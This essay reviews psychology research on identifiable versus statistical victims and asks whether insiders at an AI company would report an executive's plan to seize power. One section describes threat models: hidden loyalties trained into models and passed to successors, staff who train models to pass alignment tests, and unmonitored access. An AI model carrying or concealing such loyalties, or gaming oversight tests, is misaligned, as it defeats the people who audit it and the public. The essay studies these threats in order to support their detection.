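# Diffuse Future Harm and Identifiable Victims as Motives for Insider Disclosure

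## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study whistleblowing ask why some people report wrongdoing in their organisation while others who see it keep quiet. One plausible answer is that people speak up when they can picture who is getting hurt. If so, insiders would be less likely to report wrongs whose victims nobody can picture yet, such as an attempt by an AI company's leaders to seize power with the company's own systems.

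A laboratory worker notices that a wrong blood result has already gone out to a patient. She may not know the patient's name, but there is one particular person whose doctor may change a drug dose tomorrow because of the error. The blood-testing company Theranos put some of its staff in roughly this position. An engineer at an AI company, by contrast, finds in training records that someone has trained a model to obey one executive over everyone else and over the company's own rules. No one has been hurt yet, and perhaps no one will be, but if the executive someday uses the model to take control of a government, millions of people will be harmed, at a date the engineer can't guess.

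The patient is an identifiable victim, meaning that the harm already falls on a particular person, whether or not anyone supplies a name or a photograph. The people who would live under the executive are statistical victims, known only as part of a number or a risk. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no one stands out as its victim. Prospective harm has not happened yet and may not happen. The engineer's discovery involves both kinds of harm, but either can occur without the other. A bank that overcharges every customer by a few pence is doing diffuse harm now. If one aircraft has a cracked bolt, the harm is prospective but limited to the people on board.

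### Whistleblowing, disclosure and warning

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from the American management scholars Near and Miceli. Their 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence* applied the word to current or former members of an organisation who reveal "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of psychological research on the subject, divides this definition into three requirements: someone can observe the wrong, the wrongdoer and whistleblower belong to the same organisation, and the whistleblower informs a person or body that could put things right. The definition therefore excludes an investigative journalist and an employee who tells only her husband.

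Whether the engineer's report counts as whistleblowing depends largely on the word "illegitimate". Near and Miceli take it from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority reaches only as far as its members and society accept. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), a long study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, points out that hiding a loyalty inside a model may not be technically illegal. It can still lie far outside a company's authority. The definition also concerns practices, and the practice here is already under way because someone has trained the model. A report about that training counts as whistleblowing even though all the harm is in the future, whereas a hunch that the executive might order such training next year does not.

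Scholars disagree about who has to receive the report. Near and Miceli accept a recipient inside or outside the organisation. Fischer and Gollwitzer record that others reserve the word for reports that go outside, or that no job description requires, or that carry the reporter's name. The broad definition is more useful here, though it applies differently to the two employees. The laboratory worker can go to her director, who can recall the result. For the engineer, the person inside the company with the most power to act may be the executive in question, which leaves the board, a government body, a legislator or the press.

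Two narrower terms are also useful. A disclosure is a report that reveals facts or documents outsiders did not have. A warning is a public statement of alarm by an insider that reveals few or no new facts. Some definitions of whistleblowing cover only disclosures. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, for example, quotes one that requires the release of "non-public information, as a moral protest". An engineer who hands the training log to a regulator makes a disclosure. An engineer who resigns and writes that AI executives are gathering too much power issues a warning. The warning may bring the engineer just as much personal hardship, but it gives an investigator very little evidence.

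Near and Miceli place two decisions between seeing a wrong and reporting it. The observer first decides whether the activity is wrong, which is easier when the evidence is clear and the activity conflicts with her own values or the organisation's stated ones. She then decides whether to report it, depending on how serious the impact looks, whether she knows where to complain, whether she expects reporting to work, what she stands to lose, and whether some other course would end the wrong. The laboratory worker makes the first decision in a minute because the number is false. The engineer could spend weeks on it, wondering whether he has found a back door or a clumsy experiment in following instructions.

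### What a power grab would look like from inside

A power grab is an attempt by a few people, here the leaders of an AI company, to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. Historically, power grabs have needed many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decrees, and the reluctance of these helpers has been a real check. Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the helpers. In April 2025 it described three ways this could happen, all of which required systems much more capable than those of the time.

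One is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to the people at the top. In Forethought's illustration, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, saying these would hurt productivity. At this stage, an insider sees a design argument that his side lost. Nobody outside the company has suffered, and the decision has a respectable business reason. But the system will now carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, and these could include building hidden loyalties into its successors.

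Such secret loyalties are another route, in which a system appears to serve the company and its customers while working for one person. One generation of internal systems can pass the loyalty to the next, until loyal systems end up in government offices and military equipment. In an interview later in 2025, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson considered which staff could create such a loyalty or catch it. He thought the people best placed to create one worked in post-training, the late stage that shapes a model's personality and goals, since they could add a step that nobody reports. The alignment team, which tests for goals the company did not intend, might notice, unless the post-training staff could read its test code and train the model to pass. Davidson admitted that he did not know the laboratories' internal structure in detail, but his account suggests that the evidence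 would be an unexplained training run, a strange data set, or an old copy of the model that fails a test invented five years later.

The remaining route is exclusive access. An executive demands unmonitored access to the strongest models for himself, citing productivity or legal risk. He can also direct computing power to his own projects. Staff would see their permissions shrink and chips assigned to projects that nobody explains. Again, there is no identifiable victim and there is a possible innocent explanation, because a company has good reasons to restrict a dangerous model.

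The victims, who would be harmed later, are the citizens of the country whose government falls. Forethought also fears atrocities, control spreading to the rest of the world, and rulers whom AI systems keep in power indefinitely. In its most vivid company scenario, a firm automates its research, replaces all its employees, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the firm, the chief executive has the robots build a swarm of tiny drones to attack key officials.

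In that story, the employees leave before the first person gets hurt, and this order matters for whistleblowing. Forethought recommends whistleblower protections as a failsafe in case other kinds of transparency fail, but it works only if people inside the company can still see what is going on. An insider who waits for a victim may well wait until he no longer has a job there or access to anything worth reporting.

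The plan is also far from certain to work. Davidson told AXRP that a company coup faces a higher technical hurdle than a coup by a head of state, who can act openly and claim authority for it. The company has to hide its loyalties from auditors, its own staff and a military that already looks for spies. It would also have to keep control across hundreds of different systems in different weapons. So neither the engineer with the training log nor the people who study the question can say how likely the harm is.

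### Taking "abstract harm" apart

The word "abstract" covers several separate features of the engineer's problem, which Thomas Jones, a scholar of business ethics, distinguished in 1991. Moores, Smith and Limayem explain in *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (2018) that earlier models of ethical decisions did not distinguish releasing a dangerous product from stealing office supplies. Jones added the features of the issue itself, which he collectively called its moral intensity. According to Jordan, Diermeier and Galinsky in *The Strategic Samaritan* (2012), Jones expected intense issues to prompt action because they are more salient, stir more emotion and have more obvious consequences for other people.

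*The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments* (Morris and McDonald, 2013) describes each of the six components. The table applies them to the two employees. The scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are rough illustrations and are not taken from any study.

| Component | What it measures | Wrong blood result | Model that obeys one executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Total harm to all victims | 2: one patient, perhaps badly hurt | 5: a country or more, perhaps for good |
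| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is wrong | 5: nobody defends a false result | 3: nearly everyone abhors a coup, but an obedient model divides opinion |
| Probability of effect | Chance that the act occurs and does the expected harm | 4: the doctor will probably rely on the number | 2: depends on later choices and untried technology |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon the harm follows the act | 5: hours or days | 2: months or years |
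| Proximity | How near the victims feel, socially, psychologically or physically | 3: a stranger, but a patient of the laboratory | 2: mostly strangers, though the engineer's family is among them |
| Concentration of effect | How few people bear the harm | 5: one person | 1: the whole public |

When all the marks are added with equal weight, the blood result leads the power grab by 24 to 15. But equal weights are only a guess, because Jones never said how to combine the components, as Morris and McDonald note. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers on the model and found that only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association with ethical decisions. Immediacy, concentration and probability did moderately well, and proximity had only a weak connection. If only magnitude and social consensus are counted, the power grab leads by 8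 to 7, but changing a single mark would erase that lead. Most of the 125 papers concern ethical decisions in general, not reporting. Six of the seven studies in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a review of whistleblowing intentions, link reporting to moral intensity, but that doesn't show which component is responsible.

A five-point scale also makes the blood result look stronger than it is, because it compresses the difference between one patient and a whole population into three points. Someone who cared only about expected harm would multiply the probability of harm by the number of people harmed. A four-in-five chance of hurting one patient gives 0.8 expected victims, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance of subjugating 300 million people gives 30,000. By that measure, the engineer has a much stronger reason to speak.

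But the model is supposed to predict what people do, and their reactions may not follow the multiplication. Jones treated moral intensity as a property of the issue, while Morris and McDonald thought it depended on the perceiver. They gave 182 management students three business dilemmas, one of them about dumping solvents down a storm drain, with the damage either immediate or decades off and either local or far away. Across the dilemmas, the intensity the students perceived often differed from the intensity written into the story. An engineer could therefore know that a coup would be a catastrophe and still be unmoved by the training log.

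None of the six components is quite the same as having an identifiable victim. Proximity comes closest, and Jordan and colleagues connect it with research on "real" victims, reasoning that contact makes a person more vivid. But a named hostage on the other side of the world is identifiable and distant. If a landslide is going to kill exactly one of your neighbours, and nobody can know which, the victim is close by and the harm is concentrated, but the victim is still statistical. So the weak evidence for proximity does not show that identifiable victims make no difference, a question that needs separate evidence.

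### The inference to test

The pessimistic argument about power grabs has three premises:

1. People do more for identifiable victims than for statistical ones. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.
2. What moves people to help a victim also moves them to report whoever is doing the harm.
3. A power grab at an AI company offers an insider no identifiable victims.

If all three premises hold, we should expect insiders to be slower to disclose a power grab than an equally serious wrong with a victim they can picture. Any one of the premises could be false even if the other two are true, and the argument would then fail. That wouldn't show that insiders will speak, because the engineer has other reasons to stay silent, the first being that he can't interpret the evidence.

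Whether identifiable victims increase helping is a question for experiments, and the effect may turn out to be small or limited mostly to charity appeals.

The move from helping to reporting looks shakier, because a donor gives up a little money and injures no one, while a whistleblower accuses people she works with. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe the choice as a trade-off between loyalty to one's own organisation and fairness to those its wrongdoing harms. Vividness could therefore discourage reporting, since the people the engineer can picture best are his colleagues, who stand to lose their jobs or shares if the company falls. Some evidence still supports the premise. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of research on the finance industry, cites a finding that moral concern is associated with decisions to report even after researchers control for the organisation and the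 situation. But the review defines moral concern as caring about other people's well-being or about right and wrong, and someone who cares about right and wrong can object to a secret loyalty without picturing any victim. Much of the evidence also records only what people say they would do, and Fischer and Gollwitzer caution that intentions and actual reports do not necessarily have the same causes.

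Whether a power grab has identifiable victims depends on when the insider looks. An insider reading the training log would find none. Later, a government using AI to hunt its political opponents would be targeting specific people, and a chief executive planning drone attacks on key officials would need a list of them. An engineer who found that list would be in a position much closer to the laboratory worker's, though the company might no longer employ engineers by then.

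## Experiments on helping named and unnamed victims

Psychologists usually trace the first premise, that people do more for an identifiable victim than for statistical ones, to the economist Thomas Schelling. He wrote in a 1968 essay that the death of a particular person causes anxiety, guilt and awe, but that "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death". The usual example is Jessica McClure, a little girl who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 from the public. Small and Loewenstein (2003) observed in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

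But Jessica's donors knew her name, roughly how old she was, and what would happen if nobody got her out. Any of this could have moved them, so we can't tell from her story whether it matters in itself that a victim is identifiable. To test that, an experimenter has to hold everything else about the victim constant.

### A victim known only by a number

Small and Loewenstein tested whether singling out a victim affects giving, without telling people anything about who the victim was. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in paper tokens, then had them draw cards, and half of them lost the whole sum. Each student who still had money could give some of it to one who had lost it, known only by a number. In one version the giver drew that number before deciding how much to give, and in the other just afterwards. Nobody ever learned who the number belonged to.

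Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 for those who had yet to draw. In the first group, 46% gave at least half their money, compared with 19% in the second. But the share who gave anything hardly differed (85% and 81%), so drawing first affected how much people gave more than whether they gave.

The second experiment involved people in real need. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for filling in a survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. Half the letters said the charity had already chosen one of them for the next house, and the other half said it would choose one later. Neither version revealed which family. When the charity had already chosen, 69.5% of people donated, compared with 56.9% when it had not, and the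 average gift was $2.93 instead of $2.33.

Of the experiments on helping, these two come closest to the engineer's problem because they vary only whether the victim has already been determined. Their results are fairly fragile. The laboratory study assigned whole groups of students to a version, so its 76 participants provide rather less evidence than 76 independent ones would. The Habitat result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to 42 other students, the two versions drew similar answers about sympathy, responsibility and whether the reader had imagined the family's situation, so they couldn't tell what had caused the effect.

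### What happens when donors stop to think

Most later experiments used a stronger contrast. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) approached people around a university in Pennsylvania, again paid them $5 for a survey, and gave them an appeal from Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who faced hunger and perhaps starvation. The other had only figures, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million Ethiopians who needed immediate help. People gave an average of $2.83 in response to Rokia's appeal and $1.17 in response to the figures.

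Half of the 121 participants, however, had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave Rokia an average of only $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26, about the same as statistical victims received without the lesson. The lesson thus narrowed the gap by reducing gifts to Rokia. In a further study with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when they read only Rokia's story, but $1.43 when the figures on hunger appeared beside it. In a final study, 165 people either did arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia less than those who had described their feelings, but neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

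An insider has far longer to think than a participant deciding on a donation in a student centre. If deliberation has the same effect over weeks as over minutes, the laboratory worker should still have some sympathy for the patient, but less than at first. That would narrow the gap between her likelihood of speaking and the engineer's without making the engineer any more likely to speak. Small and colleagues suspected, however, that reflection could increase generosity towards people who arouse little immediate sympathy but plainly deserve help, such as victims in other countries. The future subjects of an illegitimate government might well belong in that group, although participants in these studies didn't have to think about anyone like them.

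The comparison with Rokia also changes several things at once. She has a name and a face, but she is also one child whom a donor can hope to save, whereas five dollars makes no visible difference to 11 million Ethiopians.

### One child or eight

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied the number of victims and the information about them separately. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to imagine that a hospital needed 1.5 million shekels for a life-saving drug. The same sum would treat either one sick child or eight, depending on the version. Some students learned nothing more, while others also learned the children's ages, names or faces. The table gives the average pledge in shekels, rounded.

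| What students knew about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they were ill | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

The age, name and photograph together nearly doubled the pledge for the single child, but details made no difference for the group of eight. Researchers call this preference for one identified victim over several the singularity effect. In the second row, however, the average pledge fell by almost half when students were told the child was two years old. No theory predicts this drop, and it was not statistically significant. With about thirty students in each cell and a few very large pledges, averages can easily move that far by chance.

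Kogut and Ritov found the pattern again among 112 other students. They then tested it with real money, paying 78 students ten shekels each and inviting donations to an organisation for children with cancer. Students shown a photograph of one child gave 6.37 shekels on average, and those shown all eight children gave 3.22. The children were young, attractive and from the students' own society, and Kogut and Ritov warned that the effect might not extend to other victims.

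If these experimental findings are right, even the list of officials in Forethought's drone scenario might do little to motivate an engineer who found it, because identifying a group of victims did not make people more willing to help.

Helping may also decline steadily as the number of victims grows, a pattern called compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) statistically combined earlier studies of this pattern in a meta-analysis. According to Meier's (2023) review, *Compassion for all*, the meta-analysis covered 41 studies and found that people intended to help less, and did help less, when the group of victims was larger. The review also describes two rival explanations. One is that people can't attend to and imagine everyone in a crowd, so the feeling weakens. The other is that people expect an overwhelming demand and dampen their own emotions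 to avoid it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who saw a single appeal. When people can compare appeals, the pattern often disappears or reverses. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) cites an experiment in which people offered twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 if they saw both options, but the same amount if they saw only one. Meier also found no sign of a preference for lone victims on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where donors see many projects side by side. Across nearly 30,000 projects, which raised around $3,500 on average, each additional person in the profile picture was associated with about 1% more donations and $25 more in total. Giving peaked at six people. These are observed differences between campaigns, and many donors were probably friends of the organisers, so the photographs may not have caused the differences.

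An employee who comes across wrongdoing usually has only that case to judge, with no others to compare it to. Large numbers have the least influence in this situation.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* and found an average correlation of r = .05 between a victim's identifiability and helping, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The effect was reliable mainly when the appeal showed a single victim or had certain other features, such as a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. An insider who learns of a power grab encounters none of these features.

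In one of the largest tests with real money, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent fundraising letters to 25,797 past donors to a charity. The letter about one identifiable victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about a statistical one. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, also did not find a difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, in donations, volunteering or support for policies. They suggested that analytical people might respond less to a single victim than others do. If so, the effect could be even weaker among engineers.

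Averages of published studies also tend to overstate effects, because journals prefer positive results and researchers leave disappointing ones unpublished. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's studies with a correction for this bias and got r = .002. They calculated that the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

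Their correction uses a method, described in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, that combines several models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that the data support. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critique of the method, objects that its estimates can shrink towards zero twice, first because of the assumptions about how large a real effect is likely to be, and then because the average includes a model in which the effect is exactly zero. For example, if the analysis starts from even odds, evidence of fifteen to one against an effect leaves about 94% of the weight on zero. If the models that allow an effect put it at .03, the average would then be roughly .002. That figure is therefore good evidence that the effect is small, but weaker evidence that it is absent.

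New experiments avoid the problem of unpublished studies. Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison between Rokia and the statistics and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the original study. According to the entry, identifiability explained .000 of the variation in donations, with a confidence interval reaching up to .003. That upper limit corresponds to a correlation of about .055 (the square root of .003), so the replication is still just compatible with Lee and Feeley's .05. It is much harder to reconcile with the original study's well-known gap between $2.83 and $1.17.

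Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, recruited 2,003 Americans online and analysed answers from 1,835. They used the original story and slightly distorted copies of the original photographs. Pledges did not depend on whether the children were identified or whether there was one child or eight, and the two factors did not interact. Neither factor changed how distressed people felt.

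This replication has weaknesses too. Participants imagined giving away up to $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov's students could name any sum. The average pledge was about $3, so many participants had little room to go higher. Only about half of the Americans saw one of the four versions that matched the original, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of .05 about two times in three. The experiment is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in Jerusalem, but it doesn't show whether a very small effect exists.

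Majumder and colleagues did find that people pledged less when the children were Russian than when they were American. In a study of 1,403 Americans, *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) likewise confirmed that donors favour their own group. The effect was d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly .25. On these figures, donors care considerably more about whether a victim belongs to their group than about whether they can identify her. This preference could make an insider either more or less likely to disclose a planned coup. The victims would include his fellow citizens, but he may identify most with his colleagues.

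### What the correlations mean in people

Suppose that 1,000 people learn of an identifiable victim, another 1,000 learn of statistical victims, and half of the 2,000 help. With a correlation of .05, 525 people in the first group would help and 475 in the second. With a correlation of .002, the numbers would be 501 and 499. The Habitat experiment implies a correlation of about .13, well over twice Lee and Feeley's average.

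If disclosure followed the middle figure, about one in ten insiders who would otherwise have spoken would stay silent because there was no identifiable victim. That would matter, especially if only a handful of people had seen the evidence, but the other nine in ten would still speak without being able to picture who is getting hurt. On the corrected figure, the difference would be too small to notice.

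An average effect near zero can also result from people reacting in opposite ways. van Houwelingen and van Dijke (2025), in *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*, proposed that concrete appeals suit people who prize loyalty, while abstract ones suit people who try to treat everyone impartially. They offered 299 British and American participants a bonus of 50 pence and asked whether they would give any of it to charity. The cause was described either concretely (serving children breakfast before school) or abstractly (addressing hunger among children). The less a person valued loyalty, the better the abstract description worked. In a second experiment, people who placed little value on loyalty gave more to a fellow participant after an exercise in abstract thinking.

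This would be good news for exposing power grabs, because the loyalty and fairness trade-off suggests that people who care less about loyalty are more likely to blow the whistle anyway. The evidence is thin, though. The analysis of the first experiment implies that most participants should have given more to the abstract cause, but the raw averages were 21.7 pence for the abstract cause and 23.9 pence for the concrete one. The idea needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

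### Which explanations would reach an insider

A weak effect among donors might still be strong inside a company if its cause is stronger there. According to Small and Loewenstein, a 1997 study compared four possible causes. Identifiable victims are more vivid. They are certain to suffer, whereas statistical victims only might. People usually hear about them after something has gone wrong, when it is easier to assign blame. And a single victim is the whole group at risk, so saving her saves everyone in it. Only the last cause found strong support, although later researchers have emphasized emotion more.

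The evidence that emotion motivates giving to identified victims comes largely from Kogut and Ritov. Their students reported more distress about the single identified child than about any other victims, and pledged more when they felt more distress. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) tested this link in five studies with 7,996 participants, who all made hypothetical pledges. In one study, 1,500 people read about poor children who would get no Christmas presents. Some also saw a photograph of a child and had to imagine her on Christmas Day, including her facial expression and what they could hear. Their distress rose from 3.9 to between 4.6 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but they pledged no more than people who had seen only the text.

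In another of these studies, the effect was reversed. Participants pledged an average of $56 after reading a letter from parents whose daughter had died of cancer, and $71 after reading a general description of a hospital's work. That may be because the girl in the letter was beyond help and the money would go to twenty other children. Even so, these studies make it hard to maintain that distress reliably leads to action. The laboratory worker may well feel worse about her patient than the engineer feels about his training log without being much more likely than he is to report the problem.

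Asking people simple questions raised pledges more than showing them photographs did. Moche and colleagues found that people who rated their feelings before deciding how much to give pledged $60, while those who decided first pledged $46. In a separate study, people who first considered what they would give to one child pledged $90 for all twenty children, while those asked only about the twenty pledged $47. An engineer who first asked himself what he would risk to protect one citizen from a dictatorship might reason in the same way, but nobody has tested this with whistleblowers.

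Another possible explanation, suggested by some earlier research, is that people help identified victims because they feel more responsible for them. In the replication by Majumder and colleagues, people who felt more responsible did pledge more, but identifying a child did not make them feel more responsible. A donor is one of thousands who could help Rokia, whereas the engineer may be one of three people at his company who have read the log. That could give him a strong sense of duty even with no particular victim in mind, unless he assumes that the other two will deal with it.

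The difference between judging before and after the fact carries over more directly, and it discourages disclosure of a power grab. People can say after a disaster who should have prevented it, but nobody can take responsibility beforehand for every tragedy that might occur. Uncertainty also discourages disclosure, since the coup may never happen, whereas the patient's result is already wrong. Both effects arise because the harm is in the future, so they would remain even if the engineer knew the name of every future victim. Unlike donors to a famine appeal, however, he could blame a particular person for an act already committed.

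The remaining explanation, that people care what share of a group they can save, probably favours the engineer. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, introduces the idea with a choice between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and saving 4,500 out of 250,000. People in the original research preferred the first, even though the number saved is the same. This preference is bad for famine appeals, where any gift helps only a tiny share of those in need. But a disclosure that stopped a power grab would protect everyone the plan threatened, so the share saved would be 100%, as it is with a girl in a well. The engineer would lose this advantage if he thought of his report as merely lowering the chance of a coup from 3% to 2%.

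This can't be the whole explanation, because in the Jerusalem experiments the drug would reach either all eight children or none, and students still favoured the single child. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, proposed that identifying victims and increasing their number work through different mental processes. If they are right, an insider could pay less attention to harm to a whole population both because the victims are unidentified and because there are many of them, and naming a victim would address only the first reason.

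### What donors did not have to risk

Participants in the American experiments with Rokia and the Habitat families could lose at most $5, which they had earned minutes earlier, and many later participants gave up nothing because the donations were imaginary. They did not know the victims and owed the charity no loyalty. Each made one decision in private, after somebody had asked for help and explained where to put the money. An insider has to decide to disclose without being asked and find someone who can act, and she may lose her job and her friends at work.

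Such costs could easily outweigh an influence that is barely detectable when only a few dollars are at stake. But donation experiments may also understate how strongly a victim can affect an insider's conscience. A photograph in a letter is a weaker stimulus than a patient whose file the insider opens every week. And no participant in these studies had helped cause the hunger or illness, while the laboratory worker may have run the faulty test herself.

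## Experiments on judging wrongdoing with unnamed victims or harm still to come

Unlike a donor, a whistleblower accuses someone, so experiments in which people assign blame or punishment are closer to an insider's choice than experiments on giving. They also raise the possibility, which research on giving does not, that anger at a wrongdoer might move an insider who has no particular victim to sympathize with. The engineer can't name a victim of the power grab, but he can probably name the executive responsible.

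### Blame when nobody is named and nothing has gone wrong

Gino, Shu and Bazerman studied almost exactly this situation in *Nameless + Harmless = Blameless* (2010). Across five laboratory studies, they reported that people judged behaviour as more unethical, and were more willing to punish it, when the victim was identifiable and also when the behaviour happened to turn out badly. If these findings apply here, the engineer's colleagues would judge the executive less harshly, both because no identifiable victim appears in the training log and because no harm has happened yet.

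The data behind the paper no longer deserve much trust. A Harvard investigation found Francesca Gino responsible for research misconduct in four other papers, all now retracted, though she denies it. Many Co-Authors is a project in which Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. In his published answers about this paper, Max Bazerman states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have what is needed to reproduce the results. Lisa Shu's answers are not yet public.

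Bazerman also joined a team that repeated one of the studies. In the original, observers rated how ethical a decision was after chance had determined its outcome. They reportedly judged the decision more harshly when it turned out badly, especially when the victim was identified. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* that the main analysis they had fixed in advance did not confirm this. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

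The five studies therefore carry practically no weight. One failed replication of one study can't prove that people ignore a victim's identity when they assign blame, but it leaves the idea that identity matters without its main support. Related research can't easily replace the five studies. In *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* (2024), Bartoš examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles on dishonesty and estimated that few would replicate. Of the 61 articles with several results, 11 contained sets of results that looked too good to be true.

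That warning also applies to *The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (2016), which reports three experiments on people who do wrong themselves. When victims were anonymous rather than identifiable, participants withheld more life-saving products, shared a payment less fairly, and cheated more. The guilt they expected to feel accounted for the whole difference. If the result holds, it applies more to the executive, who will never meet most of the people he would rule, than to the engineer. It would apply to the engineer only if he thought of his silence as something he was doing to those people, which is easier to imagine if he helped to train the model.

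Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when luck decided the result, has firmer support. Suppose two laboratory technicians skip the same check and only one sends out a wrong blood result. Many people would think worse of that technician's decision, although both took the same risk. The classic experiment, by Baron and Hershey in 1988, had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), found the bias again. However, people can think a decision was poor without thinking it was immoral, so these results don't establish the claim about ethics.

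Research on outcome bias also compares decisions known to have ended well with decisions known to have ended badly, but the outcome of the executive's decision is not yet known. The bias would matter more a year later, if the model had obeyed him without incident. Staff who learned of the training then might take the lack of incidents as a sign that the decision had been reasonable, when the executive could be waiting for a more powerful model.

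### Anger at a culprit who has a name

Small and Loewenstein's experiments on giving varied only whether the victim had already been determined. They later tried the same idea on wrongdoers, suspecting that identifying a person strengthens whatever people already feel about them, including anger. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), players in a game could share money with the group, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit at the others' expense. Players who had shared could then pay to punish those who had not. Those whose culprit had already been identified punished more than those whose culprit had not, even though the identification conveyed nothing meaningful about the person. The anger they reported accounted for the difference.

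This seems to support the argument about power grabs. The engineer knows the executive's face, voice and office, so he should be angrier at the executive than at an unknown culprit.

But the players in the game were punishing someone who had cheated them. Later studies of people who had lost nothing mostly found the opposite. Blanke and Twardawski review several of these studies in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Baron and Ritov (2009) expected identified offenders to be punished more harshly, but found that they were punished more mildly. Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut, in *Law and Identifiability* (2017), found that people were also more lenient towards identified offenders in minor cases such as littering in a park or breaking a contract. Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *What's in a Name?* (2019), examined the far more serious accusation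 of sexual harassment. Participants again viewed identified offenders more favourably, and were less willing to support disciplinary action or criminal charges against them.

Kogut obtained both results in one experiment in 2011. Participants who imagined themselves as the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who took the offender's point of view wanted to punish him less. In a further study, participants who were given no point of view to adopt were also milder towards the identified offender.

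Blanke and Twardawski suggest that victims concentrate on the harm, so a specific offender gives them someone to be angry at. They think bystanders pay relatively more attention to what the offender intended, and start to understand his reasons and feel some empathy once he becomes a particular person. They planned to test this with a story about a pickpocket, in which the reader is either the person robbed or someone who hears about it. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan for a scheme that reviews studies before researchers collect the data. This explanation is still only a hypothesis, and the studies behind it differ in many ways besides who did the punishing.

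The engineer fits neither role exactly. As a citizen he is one of the future victims, but so far he has lost nothing. He also works with the executive, and may know that the company is short of money, that a rival is catching up, and that the executive has kept his word before. This makes it easier for him to see the executive's side. Blanke and Twardawski cite evidence that bystanders punish people they feel close to less severely. But Conry-Murray points to the "black sheep effect", in which people punish members of their own group more than outsiders for the same offence. An engineer who joined the company because he believed in its stated mission might react this way.

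Bystanders' interest in intentions could also help or hurt the case for disclosure. If the log showed that someone meant to hide a loyalty, a bystander could condemn the plan before anyone got hurt. But if it showed only what the model learned to do, bystanders could interpret it charitably, and a colleague who likes the executive probably would.

One set of experiments does not fit the division between victims and bystanders. *Of facts and faces* (Seubert) reports three preregistered experiments with 324 participants in total. Each participant watched one player treat another unfairly and could spend some of their own resources to punish the offender or compensate the victim. A photograph of the offender increased punishment, even though these participants were bystanders. His name and a unique personal fact about him made no difference. So a face might provoke people where a name doesn't,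 perhaps because it draws attention automatically. But an engineer who has seen an executive at company meetings for years is unlikely to be affected by seeing him again.

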